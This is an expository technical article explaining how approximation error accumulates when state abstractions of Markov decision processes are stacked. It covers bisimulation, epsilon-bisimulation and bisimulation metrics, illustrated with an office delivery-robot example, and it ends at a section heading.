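# How approximation error compounds when abstractions are stacked across many levels

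## What a stack of abstractions is and what counts as error

An abstraction is a simpler model that stands in for a more detailed one. A road map leaves out trees and parked cars, but a driver can still use it to cross town. Most abstractions are slightly wrong, and people usually build further abstractions on top of them, which creates a stack. The ground model, at the bottom, is the most detailed description in the stack and the final standard for everything above it. Each step up, from one model to the next simpler one, is a link. If each link in a stack of ten is one per cent off, the top may be about ten per cent off, but the error may also be far smaller or far larger, depending largely on what the one per cent measures.

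The theory is most developed for decision processes. Operations researchers were merging similar states to save computation in the 1970s. *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2019) traces the practice to Ward Whitt's 1978 work on approximating dynamic programs. The same problem arises in causal modelling and in interpretations of neural networks.

### A delivery robot

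A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states and a set of actions. Its reward function R(s, a) gives the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and its transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that the expected reward and these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

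Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building with five floors, twenty rooms per floor and a hundred grid cells per room. In the ground model, the state is the cell where the robot stands, so there are 10,000 states. Each action is a move of one cell north, south, east or west, or of one floor up or down where there is a lift. The wheels sometimes slip, so a move north might succeed with probability 0.98. A delivery earns a reward of 1.

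A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value function V^π(s) is the total reward the robot can expect if it starts in s and follows π, with rewards further off counting for less. It satisfies

V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) · V^π(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. Let γ be 0.99. A parcel delivered a hundred steps from now then counts for about 0.37 of a parcel delivered at once, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1−γ) = 100. That figure is also roughly how many steps ahead matter. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

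### From cells to rooms

An abstraction map φ assigns each state of one model to a state of a simpler one. For example, mapping each cell to the room that contains it can reduce 10,000 states to 100. Some merging introduces no error. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the example of a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. Only the distance along the hallway affects the best action or its value, so all the cells in a row across it can become one state.

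A map settles which states go together and leaves open how the merged state behaves. The usual recipe is to average. Give each cell s a weight w(s), with the weights in each room adding up to 1, and define the room model by

R₁(x, a) = Σ w(s) · R(s, a)

T₁(x′ | x, a) = Σ w(s) · T(s′ | s, a),

where s runs over the cells of room x and s′ over the cells of room x′. That the weights form a probability distribution within each merged state is the only restriction *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) places on them, so one map gives rise to many abstract models.

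Suppose a corridor is a line of ten cells with a door at the east end, and the robot's wheels never slip. When the robot moves east, it leaves the corridor with probability 1 from the last cell and 0 from any other. Merging the cells with equal weights turns the corridor into a single state that the robot leaves with probability 0.1 at each step, however long it has been there, which is not the true probability for any of the cells.

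Sometimes no choice of weights would be right. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example with five states. From the start, action *a* leads to one middle state and action *b* to the other, and the two middle states lead to different end states. After the middle states are merged, the probability that action *a* leads to a particular end state is 1 if the previous action was *a* and 0 if it was *b*, so the merged process no longer has the Markov property. Averaging over the merged states produces a proper MDP, but it only approximates the original.

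*Projection Abstractions in Planning Under the Lenses of Abstractions for MDPs* (2024) reports that weights that vary by action can give a closer fit. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a method that keeps the whole range of possible probabilities as an interval. For the corridor, that interval would run from 0 to 1, which is correct but nearly useless.

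### From rooms to floors, and back down

A second map, φ₂, sends each room to its floor. The composite φ₂(φ₁(s)) sends each cell s to its floor, so it is also an abstraction map. If w₁ weights the cells within rooms and w₂ weights the rooms within floors, averaging twice gives exactly the same model as averaging once from cells to floors with weights w₂(φ₁(s)) · w₁(s). A stack of this kind is therefore always equivalent to one large abstraction. People build it in steps because the ground model is too big to handle at once, and for the same reason they often cannot run an end-to-end check, which tests the top model directly against the ground model.

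That result assumes that the actions stay the same at every level, but "move one cell north" is a poor action for a robot whose states are whole floors. Designers therefore tend to abstract actions along with states. An option is an abstract action, a policy that the robot follows from a set of starting states until some stopping condition holds. In Abel's hierarchy, the options at each level are policies over the states one level down.

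We turn a top-level policy into a ground policy one level at a time. The robot's current cell determines its room and floor. For that floor, the top policy picks an option, such as "go up to the third floor". That option is a policy over rooms, and for the current room it picks another option, such as "leave through the east door". That second option is a policy over cells, and for the current cell it picks the action "one cell east". Doing this for every cell gives an ordinary ground policy. Abel notes that each deterministic policy, at any level, yields exactly one ground policy. A policy over floors has no reward of its own, so its value is the value of the corresponding ground policy.

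### Model error, value gap and value loss

Three quantities are called error. Model error is the difference between two models in their one-step rewards and transition probabilities. The value gap is the difference between the value an abstract model predicts for a state and the state's true value. Value loss is the reward the robot gives up in the ground model by following a policy expressed in the abstract model.

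The corridor has a large model error but a small value gap and no value loss. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 when it goes through the door, and the job ends there. In the last cell, the abstract model is off by 0.9 in both the reward and the probability of leaving. It predicts a value of 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.917, for the whole corridor. The true values run from 0.914 at the west end to 1 at the door, so the value gap is at most 0.083. The value loss is zero because "go east" is the best action in both models.

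A model can be completely wrong about part of an environment and still have no value gap. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) consider states with a component that doesn't affect the value of any policy, like the picture on a screen in the robot's lobby. A model can assign any dynamics to the picture and still give every policy its exact value. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives every policy its exact value, an optimal policy for the model is also optimal in the real environment.

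A small model error can make a value prediction badly wrong. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step in service, with a discount factor of 0.99, and at each step there is a one per cent chance that the lift jams and permanently ends its service. An abstract model that leaves out the jamming predicts a value of 100, but the true value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), about 50. The value loss depends on the alternatives. If every route uses that lift, the loss is zero because no better policy exists. If there is also a slower lift that never jams and lets the robot earn 0.9 a step, the better policy is worth 90. The abstract model still ranks the fast lift first, so the robot loses about 40.

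The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* give a general bound for rewards no larger than 1, in which the value gap is at most the model error times 1/(1−γ)². The notes measure error in the transitions by adding up the absolute differences in probability, so moving one per cent from one outcome to another counts as 0.02. Most engineers would be pleased with an error that small, but with γ = 0.99 it gives a bound of 200. No value in this problem can exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules out no possible error.

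Planning can make matters worse because it searches for whatever the model rates highly, including actions the model overrates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners that assign high value to actions that would never succeed in reality. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a system that predicts compact codes for camera images and plans by choosing moves that end near the goal's code. It was trained mainly to predict a short way ahead. On a task with a wall in the way, it succeeded 52.8% of the time, since two codes can be close together when the places they represent are not. Success rose to 83.6% after the researchers trained it on longer predictions and on which goals are reachable in the time available, and let the planner use that information. This was the clearest gain among the five tasks they tried, but they changed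 several things at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one error.

Small errors in stored values can also cause large losses. Suppose the robot is waiting in a charging bay that costs 0.019 a step, next to a free bay. The true optimal value of both bays is 0, because the robot can move to the free one and pay nothing. Suppose also that its stored values are off by only 0.01, too high for the paid bay and too low for the free one, and that it picks each move by looking one step ahead. With γ = 0.99, staying scores −0.019 + 0.99 × 0.01 = −0.0091, and moving scores 0.99 × (−0.01) = −0.0099. The robot therefore stays, and it makes the same choice at every later step, for a total discounted loss of 1.9, which is 190 times the error in the stored values. *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) limits such losses to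 2γ/(1−γ) times the largest error in the stored values, or 198 times here.

Van Roy also built an example of this kind in which the merging itself produces the misleading values. The process spends nearly all its time in two states, each grouped with many states that it seldom enters. These rare states carry high penalties in one group and low penalties in the other. If all states are weighted equally, the rare states determine the averages, and the resulting policy incurs an avoidable penalty forever. Weighting each state by how often the process visits it makes the resulting policy optimal. However, the visits depend on the policy and the policy depends on the weights, and Van Roy knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find a consistent solution for a broad class of problems.

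The factor is much smaller if the model predicts the value of *every* policy to within some margin. If the robot then follows the policy the model ranks best, *Approximate Planning* shows that the value loss is at most twice the margin, because the model can overrate that policy by one margin and underrate the true best policy by another. This bound does not apply to the charging bay example, where the stored values were nearly right for the optimal policy but badly wrong for the policy the robot followed. A reported value gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which policies it covers.

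### Across levels and along the process

Error can build up in two directions, and writers use "compounding" for both. Along the process, it builds up from one time step to the next within a single model (or, in a neural network, from one layer to the next). Each prediction becomes the input to the following one, so the model soon has to predict from states that are already wrong. If a model adds an error of at most ε at each step and stretches existing differences between states by at most a factor L, then the error after one more step is at most L times the old error plus ε. Repeating this K times, as Li and colleagues do, gives a limit of

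ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and fifty steps, the limit is 0.5 when L is 1, 11.6 when L is 1.1, and below 0.1 when L is 0.9.

Calculating total reward adds another sum over time. In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026), the error from the reward model grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the error from the transitions can grow with the square of that number. Transition errors can grow faster because a wrong transition leaves the robot in the wrong place for all the remaining steps, whereas a wrong reward affects the total only once. The square in 1/(1−γ)² arises for the same reason.

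Error builds up across levels as each description is replaced by a simpler one, first from cells to rooms and then from rooms to floors, even if no time passes. There is also a trade-off between error across levels and error over time. Crossing the building may take three hundred moves between cells but only a handful of decisions about floors, so a plan made on floors feeds far fewer predictions back into the model. However, each of those predictions includes the error from every simplification beneath it.

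Whether anyone can rely on the top of a stack depends on three questions. The first is whether the composite abstraction exists. The composite map and the averaged model always do, but the composite may lack the property that justified each link. Two links that each merge only states that are nearly alike can together merge states that are not, though exact equivalences such as bisimulation avoid this problem. The second question is whether the errors of the links bound the error of the composite, and if so, whether those errors add, multiply or shrink. The third is whether the bounded quantity is the one we care about. As the lift shows, a guarantee about one-step probabilities is a poor substitute for one about lost reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model should be judged only on the policies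 and value functions that people will use it with. As they include more of these, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect one is left.

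## Why exact equivalence survives stacking and near-equivalence does not

Merging the cells in each row across a wide hallway costs nothing, because those cells behave identically in every way that matters to the robot. Bisimulation gives "behave identically" a precise meaning. Computer scientists first used it to compare concurrent programs. Dean and Givan based a method for shrinking MDPs on it in 1997, and they developed the theory further with Greig in 2003. As Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) state it in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a bisimulation sorts states into classes so that any two states s and t in one class satisfy

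R(s, a) = R(t, a) and T(C | s, a) = T(C | t, a)

for every action a and every class C. Here T(C | s, a) is the total probability of moving from s into C.

This definition is circular because the condition that defines the classes refers to them. The standard algorithm avoids this by starting with all states in one class and splitting any class that violates the condition, until none does. The result is the coarsest bisimulation, the one with the fewest classes.

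Bisimulation is so strict that it allows no merging in the ten-cell corridor, although a single merged state was good enough to pick the best action. The only reward is 1, for going through the door at the east end. The first round of splitting separates the last cell, because moving east earns a reward only there. The second round separates the ninth cell, because only the ninth leads east into the class of the last one. After nine rounds, every cell is in its own class.

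When states are bisimilar, the averaging weights don't matter, because every member of a class contributes the same number. The value gap is also zero. With one step to go, members of a class have equal values because they have equal rewards. If their values are equal with m steps to go, they are also equal with m + 1, since the members get the same reward now and have the same chance of reaching each class next. As m grows, these values approach the true ones.

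### Renaming actions

Bisimulation compares "move east" in one state with "move east" in another. Suppose a robot's charger stands in the north-east corner of a room of ten by ten cells. The cell three steps west of the charger and the cell three steps south of it are mirror images. Moving east from the first cell brings the robot closer to the charger, but moving east from the second runs it into the wall, so the two cells are not bisimilar.

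Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, extended Dean and Givan's method to cover such cases. Their tool, the MDP homomorphism, has two parts: a map f from states to abstract states and, for each state s, a map g_s from the actions in s to abstract actions. Together they must satisfy

R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)

T′(x | f(s), g_s(a)) = Σ T(t | s, a),

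where R′ and T′ belong to the abstract model and the sum runs over all states t that f sends to x. In the charger room, f folds the room along the diagonal through the charger, and on one side of the fold g_s swaps north with east and south with west. If the wheels slip in the same mirrored way, this reduces 100 states to 55: ten on the diagonal and 45 mirrored pairs.

To use an abstract policy, the robot takes any action that g_s maps to the abstract action the policy picks. If the policy is optimal in the abstract model, the resulting behaviour is optimal in the ground model.

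### Why exact links compose

Suppose two exact links lead from cells to rooms and from rooms to floors, and that cells s and t end up on the same floor by way of rooms x and y. Then

R(s, a) = R₁(x, a) = R₁(y, a) = R(t, a).

The outer equalities hold because the first link is exact, and the middle equality holds because the second link is exact. The same argument works for transitions. The probability of moving from s to a given floor is the sum of the probabilities of moving from x to each room on that floor. This sum is the same for y, so t has the same probability as s of moving to that floor. The composite map is therefore a bisimulation of the ground model, and repeating the argument extends the result to any number of links.

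Homomorphisms compose in the same way. The composite renames an action by the rule for its cell, then by the rule for its room. Substituting one pair of equations into the other gives equations of the same form. The value gap is zero at every link, so the top model's values are correct.

Stacking exact abstractions adds no error, but it achieves little that a single link could not. If the first link uses the coarsest bisimulation, a second bisimulation has nothing left to merge, because any further merging would give a coarser bisimulation of the ground model. A second exact link helps only if the first merged fewer states than it could have, or if the second uses a looser kind of equivalence, such as a homomorphism.

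### How a tiny change destroys an exact match

Ferns and colleagues give an example with four states, s, t, u and v, and a single action. Only v gives a reward. State s leads to v with probability 1 − p, t leads to v with probability 1 − q, and u never leads to v. States s and t are bisimilar exactly when p = q. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.5000001, s and t fall into different classes, just as they would if q were 0.9. Yet with γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, their values differ by less than a millionth.

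Bisimilarity is just as sensitive to small changes in reward. If the reward at v is 0, all four states are bisimilar. If it is one millionth, and p and q differ and are both below 1, no two states are bisimilar.

This is a practical problem for anyone who estimates probabilities from data. *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation* (Kiefer and Tang, 2021) tests it on labelled Markov chains, which have no actions or rewards. Each state has a label, and only states with the same label can match. Exact bisimulation reduced one chain, a model of a randomised protocol for five processes, from 32 states to 4. When Kiefer and Tang replaced the true probabilities with sampled estimates accurate to about 0.0001, exact bisimulation reduced the chain only to 23 states. An algorithm that tolerated differences of 0.001 reduced it to 4 again.

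Choosing the tolerance takes some care. In a larger chain, exact bisimulation reduced 1,349 states to 647, but only to 961 after the researchers added noise. Tolerances of 0.001 and 0.01 both brought the count back to 647. A tolerance of 0.1 gave 196 states, so the algorithm had merged states that really were different.

### Equivalent up to ε

The best-studied tolerant version is ε-bisimulation, which Josée Desharnais and colleagues introduced in 2008. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, define it for labelled Markov chains as a symmetric relation between states with the same label. If s and t are related, then for every set of states A,

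P(A | s) ≤ P(N(A) | t) + ε,

where N(A) contains A and every state related to a member of A. In other words, t can imitate any move that s makes, with a shortfall in probability of at most ε, as long as near-equivalent destinations count as the same. Tracol, Desharnais and Zhioua (2011), in *Computing Distances between Probabilistic Automata*, extend the definition to systems in which the same action in the same state can have several alternative sets of outcome probabilities, with no rule for which set applies. They also turn it into a distance, the smallest ε at which two states match, which makes it a relative of the bisimulation metrics that measure how nearly equivalent two states are.

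Exact bisimilarity is transitive, so if s matches t and t matches u, then s matches u. Under ε-bisimilarity, if s matches t to within ε₁ and t matches u to within ε₂, then s is only guaranteed to match u to within ε₁ + ε₂. When both matches are exact, both tolerances are zero, so the bound stays at zero.

Spork and colleagues show how small differences can add up along a chain of states. In their example, there are 101 states, numbered 0 to 100, and state i moves to a state x with probability i/100. Each state is 0.01-bisimilar to the next, but state 0 never moves to x and state 100 always does.

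Near-equivalence also weakens over time. For two ε-bisimilar states, the probability of any event that depends only on the next k steps can differ by as much as 1 − (1 − ε)^k, and some chains reach this limit exactly. With ε = 0.01 and a hundred steps, the limit is 0.63. If three links in the stack each have the full error of 0.01, ε becomes 0.03 and the limit rises to 0.95.

For events with no deadline, there may be no useful limit on the error. A state that moves to a goal with probability ε at each step, and otherwise stays put, is ε-bisimilar to a state that always stays put. Yet the first is certain to reach the goal eventually, and the second never does. The jamming lift in the office building is an example.

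Some tolerances multiply from link to link. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) adds a second tolerance, δ, which limits the difference between the logarithms of the rates at which a process leaves two linked states. These differences add, so after n links the rates can differ by a factor of up to e^(nδ). With δ = 0.1, ten links allow a factor of 2.7.

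### Drifting representatives

Drift can arise even if every link passes its own check. For example, four absorbing states, which the robot can never leave, might give rewards of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 at every step, with a tolerance of 0.01.

The first link merges the states in pairs, with 0.01 representing the lower pair and 0.02 the upper pair. These two representatives differ by 0.01, so the second link merges them too. No merge involved a difference of more than 0.01, but the final class runs from 0.00 to 0.03. With γ = 0.9, an absorbing state is worth ten times its reward, so the true values within this class differ by up to 0.3.

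Let ε be the tolerance, and let E be the largest distance from any ground state to its representative. Each link chooses one of the existing representatives to stand for the merged class. A ground state may have been E away from its old representative, and the new representative may be up to ε from the old one. So E grows by at most ε per link, and after n links it is at most nε.

Now take two ground states that the n-th link brings together. Each is at most (n − 1)ε from its old representative, and the two representatives are at most ε apart. Therefore

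D ≤ (n − 1)ε + ε + (n − 1)ε = (2n − 1)ε.

For two links this gives 3ε, the 0.03 in the example. Longer stacks can also reach the limit. With six states whose rewards run from 0.00 to 0.05 in steps of 0.01, the first link can merge 0.00 into 0.01 and 0.05 into 0.04. The second merges 0.01 into 0.02 and 0.04 into 0.03, and the third merges 0.02 with 0.03. The final class spans 0.05, five times the tolerance. Ten links can reach nineteen times the tolerance, which is a difference in value of 1.9 when γ = 0.9.

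If the top model only has to predict the value of each ground state, the relevant error is E, which grows in proportion to the number of links. D, which grows almost twice as fast, matters when someone tests one member of a class and assumes that the others behave the same way.

Kiefer and Tang prove a result of the first type for Markov chains. They form an approximate quotient by changing each state's transition probabilities by at most ε in total and then merging the states that have become exactly bisimilar. A stack of i such quotients is an approximate quotient of the ground chain with tolerance at most iε.

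The choice of representative affects the drift. If each link merges classes in pairs and uses the midpoint of the two old representatives, E grows by only ε/2 per link and D is at most nε. In the four-state example, the midpoints would be 0.005 and 0.025, too far apart for the second merge. Comparing all the ground states in two classes before merging them would prevent the drift altogether, but requires access to the ground model at every level.

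A poorly chosen rule for grouping states can produce the same drift within a single link. In *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2006) tested a greedy procedure that adds a state to a class if it is close enough to any one member. This rule doesn't limit how far apart two members of a class can be, so a row of states, each within the tolerance of its neighbour, can all end up in one class however long the row is.

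### Forcing near-equivalence into classes

An abstraction map must put each state into exactly one class, so being in the same class is transitive. Anyone who builds a map from ε-bisimilarity has to impose transitivity, because the relation lacks it. Spork and colleagues examined what happens when a definition requires transitivity from the start.

With near-equivalence, there may therefore be no single best map. If s is close to t and t is close to u, but s is not close to u, a map can merge t with either neighbour but not with both. Two people can then follow the same rule correctly and build different stacks, whereas exact bisimulation always has one coarsest solution.

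Tolerances also no longer add reliably, even if one of the links is exact. Suppose that u₂ and u₃ are exactly bisimilar, and that u₁ and u₄ are each within ε of them but not of each other. A map can pair u₁ with u₂ and u₃ with u₄ and stay within the tolerance. But if an earlier exact link has merged u₂ with u₃, the merged state can join u₁ or u₄ but not both. Spork and colleagues use this pattern to build two chains that match to within ε but stop matching once an exact link has simplified one of them. Kiefer and Tang's sum still holds because it applies only to comparisons between a quotient and the chains below it, whereas this definition applies to any two chains.

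Requiring transitivity also makes a match harder to find. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two states are ε-bisimilar. When the relation must be transitive, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Checking a proposed map remains easy.

Kiefer and Tang show that even a single merge of two ε-bisimilar states can go wrong. Their example has three states and an end state x. From s₃, the system stays in s₃ about three quarters of the time and otherwise moves to x, and s₂ behaves nearly the same way. From s₁, it stays in s₁ half the time and moves to s₂ or x a quarter of the time each. States s₁ and s₃ are ε-bisimilar only because a move to s₂ counts as nearly the same as a move to s₃.

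If a map merges s₁ with s₃ and leaves s₂ separate, the resulting quotient has a tolerance of at least 1/4 + ε, however small ε is, because one member of the new class often moves to s₂ and the other never does. Merging s₂ with s₃ instead would give a tolerance of only ε, and merging all three would give 2ε.

In this case, the increase is mostly in the model error. The merged chain still moves to x about a quarter of the time from each of its other states, so it predicts nearly correctly when the process will end. Ravindran and Barto also relax the exact conditions for homomorphisms in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, and for MDPs the question becomes how much such an error can reduce the reward.

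## Bisimulation metrics as a measure of how nearly equivalent two states are

A bisimulation metric gives every pair of states a distance that is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar and that changes smoothly as rewards and transition probabilities change. Ferns and colleagues built such metrics for MDPs to avoid the brittleness of exact bisimulation. Their distance also bounds the difference between two states' values.

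### The cheapest way to move probability

To compare two states, we have to compare the states they lead to. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is easy to compute but ignores how alike those states are. Suppose that going east takes the robot from one cell to cell x and from another to a different cell y. The two next-state distributions have no state in common, so their total variation distance is 1, whether x and y are nearly equivalent or very different.

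The Kantorovich distance (also called the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance) takes the places into account. Picture one distribution, P, as piles of sand on the states, and the other, Q, as the piles someone wants there instead. Moving one unit of sand from x to y costs d(x, y), the distance between the two states. The Kantorovich distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns P into Q:

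K(P, Q) = min Σ λ(x, y) · d(x, y).

Here λ(x, y) is the amount of probability moved from x to y. The amounts leaving x must add up to P(x), and those arriving at y to Q(y). If x and y are 0.02 apart, the cost in the example is 0.02. If all distinct states are 1 apart, the Kantorovich distance equals the total variation distance.

The Kantorovich distance between P and Q can also be found by assigning a number to each state so that no two numbers differ by more than the distance between their states. Over all such assignments, the largest amount by which the average under P can exceed the average under Q equals the Kantorovich distance. The proof that the distance between two states bounds the difference in their values depends on this fact.

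### A distance defined in terms of itself

Ferns and colleagues require the distance to satisfy

d(s, t) = max over a of [ c_R · |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T · K(T(· | s, a), T(· | t, a)) ],

where K uses d itself as the cost of moving probability. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the positive weights c_R and c_T add up to at most 1, so no distance exceeds 1. The natural choice is c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ, which the examples below use unless they give other weights.

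This definition is circular, like that of bisimulation, and we can again resolve it by iteration. We start with a distance of zero between all states, calculate the right-hand side for every pair, and repeat the calculation with the new distances. After one round, the distances reflect only immediate rewards, and after two they also reflect the rewards one step later.

Distances never fall from one round to the next, because increasing the distances over which sand is moved cannot reduce the total work of any plan. They also cannot exceed 1, so they settle at a limit, which satisfies the equation. Such a solution is called a fixed point, and this one is the least fixed point. Any other solution is at least zero everywhere, so it is at or above the first guess and the result of every later round.

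After n rounds, the distances are within c_T^n of the limit. With c_T = 0.99, it takes 459 rounds to get within 0.01. Each round requires solving the sand-moving problem for every action and every pair of states.

At the limit, two states at distance zero have equal rewards and a moving cost of zero. The moving cost is zero only if both states have the same probability of leading to each group of states at distance zero from one another, so the two states are bisimilar. Conversely, bisimilar states stay at distance zero in every round.

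### From distance to value

The main result of Ferns and colleagues is that if γ ≤ c_T, then

c_R · |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t),

where V* is the optimal value.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps the robot has left. With none left, all values and distances are zero. We assume the inequality holds with n steps left and prove it for n + 1. For any action, the difference between s and t has two parts: the difference in immediate reward, and γ times the difference in the average n-step value of the next state. The first part, multiplied by c_R, is the reward term in the definition. To bound the second part, we treat c_R times the n-step values as prices. By assumption, no two of these prices differ by more than the distance between their states, so their averages differ by at most the moving cost. The second part, multiplied by c_R, is therefore at most γ times the moving cost, which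 is no more than c_T times the moving cost. The values of the best actions at s and t differ by at most the largest difference for any single action, which completes the induction.

The weight c_T acts as the metric's discount factor. If c_T were smaller than γ, the metric would discount later rewards more heavily than the value function does, and two states could be close under the metric even though their values differed widely.

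The four-state example shows that the bound can be exact. Assume that u and v are absorbing, that v pays a reward r at every step, and that s and t lead to u whenever they do not lead to v. The distance between u and v satisfies d(u, v) = (1 − γ)r + γ · d(u, v), so it equals r. To turn the distribution from s into the one from t, only an amount |p − q| has to move between u and v. Therefore

d(s, t) = γ · |p − q| · r.

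The true values of s and t differ by γ · |p − q| · r/(1 − γ), and the distance is exactly c_R times this difference. With γ = 0.9, r = 1, p = 0.5 and q = 0.5000001, the distance is 0.00000009. Weights of c_T = 0.95 and c_R = 0.05 give a looser bound on the difference in value, 19 · |p − q|, when the true difference is 9 · |p − q|.

In the ten-cell corridor, the bound is very loose. Let γ be 0.99, and suppose that "go east" is the only action. The last cell is worth 1, and the cell before it is worth 0.99 because its reward comes one step later. Their rewards differ by 1 at the first step, when only the robot that started in the last cell collects its reward, and by 1 again at the second, when only the other robot does. The metric discounts the second difference by γ and adds it to the first, so its bound on the difference in value is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, which is 199 times the true difference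 of 0.01. The bound is so loose because the metric counts every difference in reward as positive, so a gain at one step can't cancel a loss at a later one.

### Merging states that are close together

Suppose someone merges states into classes and averages over each class with equal weights. Let g(s) be the average distance from s to the members of its class. Ferns and colleagues show that the value gap at s is at most

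(1/c_R) · [ g(s) + γ/(1−γ) · max g ].

The first term covers the merging of s itself, and the second covers all the merged states that the process may enter later.

A simple way to form classes is to pick seed states and group each with the states within ε of it. Two states in the same class are then at most 2ε apart, so their values differ by at most 2ε/(c_R(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9 and c_R = 0.1, this bound is 200ε. No value in such a problem exceeds 10, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.05.

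Ferns and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid with γ set to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They built classes at many tolerances, solved each merged model and compared its values with the true ones. The bound based on average distances was much tighter than the simple 2ε bound, and its curve closely followed the shape of the actual error. Both bounds became looser as γ rose. The grid was small enough to inspect every class. They also computed all the distances in advance, which they called impractical for real use.

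They also tested a metric that ran 100 to 10,000 times faster. It treats any two destination states as fully different unless they are exactly bisimilar. At high γ, however, it jumped from merging no cells to merging all 25, as one would expect of a metric that still depends on exact matches one step ahead.

### Adding distances along a stack

A metric on the states of one MDP can also compare states of different models if we combine all the models in a stack into one large MDP, with no transitions between them. Each state keeps the value it had in its own model, and the metric now gives a distance between a cell and a room, or between a room and a floor. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) defines the distance between two MDPs this way, as the distance between their starting states in the combined MDP.

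Near-equivalence is not transitive, but distances obey the triangle inequality. If cell s belongs to room x and room x belongs to floor y, then

d(s, y) ≤ d(s, x) + d(x, y).

Let D₁ be the largest distance between any cell and its room, D₂ the largest distance between any room and its floor, and so on. With n links, the gap between the true value of a ground state and the value that the top model predicts for it is at most

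(D₁ + D₂ + … + D_n)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and three links at a distance of 0.001 each, the gap is at most 0.3, on a scale where values can reach 100. The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, applies once to the sum of the distances, so a fourth link adds its distance to that sum but does not multiply the bound by another 100.

The triangle inequality holds because moving plans can be joined. If one plan moves the sand from cells to rooms and another moves it from rooms to floors, carrying out both in turn moves it from cells to floors. This takes no more work than the two plans combined, and the best direct plan may take less. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) uses this argument to prove the inequality for any three MDPs without building the combined process. Comparing the office building's 10,000 cells directly with its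 100 rooms then covers a million pairs, instead of the over 100 million in the combined process. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) defines a distance between whole MDPs that also satisfies the triangle inequality.

The distances in the sum are between a state and its image in the next model, not between the states that were merged. Suppose each ground state lies within ε of the representative of its class, and the abstract model copies the representative's behaviour. Let D be the largest distance between a ground state and its abstract image. The representative and its abstract copy behave identically for one step, after which their successors may be up to D apart. So D ≤ ε + γD, and therefore D ≤ ε/(1 − γ). Tao and colleagues prove this bound, which is half the earlier one. Anyone who records only the distances between merged states still has to allow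 for the factor 1/(1 − γ) at every link.

The same problem arises if we know only the one-step model error of each link. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step in service, with γ = 0.99, and that any of three faults can end its service for good. Each fault has a one per cent chance at every step, and no two occur together. The first link leaves out one fault, the second another, and the third the last.

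| Model | Faults included | Value in service | One-step error of the link from the model below | Distance on that link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 3 | 25.2 | – | – |
| After link 1 | 2 | 33.6 | 0.01 | 0.084 |
| After link 2 | 1 | 50.3 | 0.01 | 0.167 |
| After link 3 | 0 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.497 |

The distances add up to 0.748, and dividing this by 1 − γ gives 74.8, exactly the gap between the top model and the ground model. Adding the three one-step errors and dividing by 1 − γ gives only 3. All three links have the same one-step error, but the last link's distance is six times the first's, because a robot with no other faults has more future service to lose.

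Tao and colleagues show how to turn one-step errors into valid distances. With the weights used here, a link's distance is at most its largest reward error plus γ/(1 − γ) times its largest error in total variation. This gives 0.99 for each link in the table, close to the maximum of 1. Together, the three links give a bound of 297 on a gap that cannot exceed 100. The bounds still add from link to link, but each already contains a factor of about 100.

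Tao and colleagues also compared the two kinds of measurement on a real wireless network with three users. They used operating data to build hundreds of simulated versions of the network, trained an agent in each one, and then tested every agent on the real network. An agent's throughput loss rose roughly in proportion to the distance between its simulation and the real network. A measure based on one-step total variation showed a similar trend but separated good simulations from bad ones visibly less well. Each comparison involved a single link, so the experiment supports using the distance to measure one link but does not test summing it over several.

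Moving policies between models takes more care than moving value predictions. For models with the same actions, Tao and colleagues bound the value loss when a policy moves from one model to another. The bound is 2/(1 − γ) times the distance, expressed in units of value, plus (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the loss the policy already had. With γ = 0.9, these factors are 20 and 19. If three links each have a distance of D in units of value, and the policy is optimal in the top model, applying the bound one link at a time gives 20D after the first link, 400D after the second and 7,620D after the third. Adding the distances first and moving the policy to the ground model in a single step gives 60D. The robot behaves identically in both cases, so most of the 7,620D comes from the method of calculation.

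This argument assumes that a step means the same thing at every level. The models share a discount factor, and a move between floors counts as one step, just as a move between cells does. An option such as "go up to the third floor" may take a hundred ground steps, so the argument does not cover it without changes.

### Matching actions with different names

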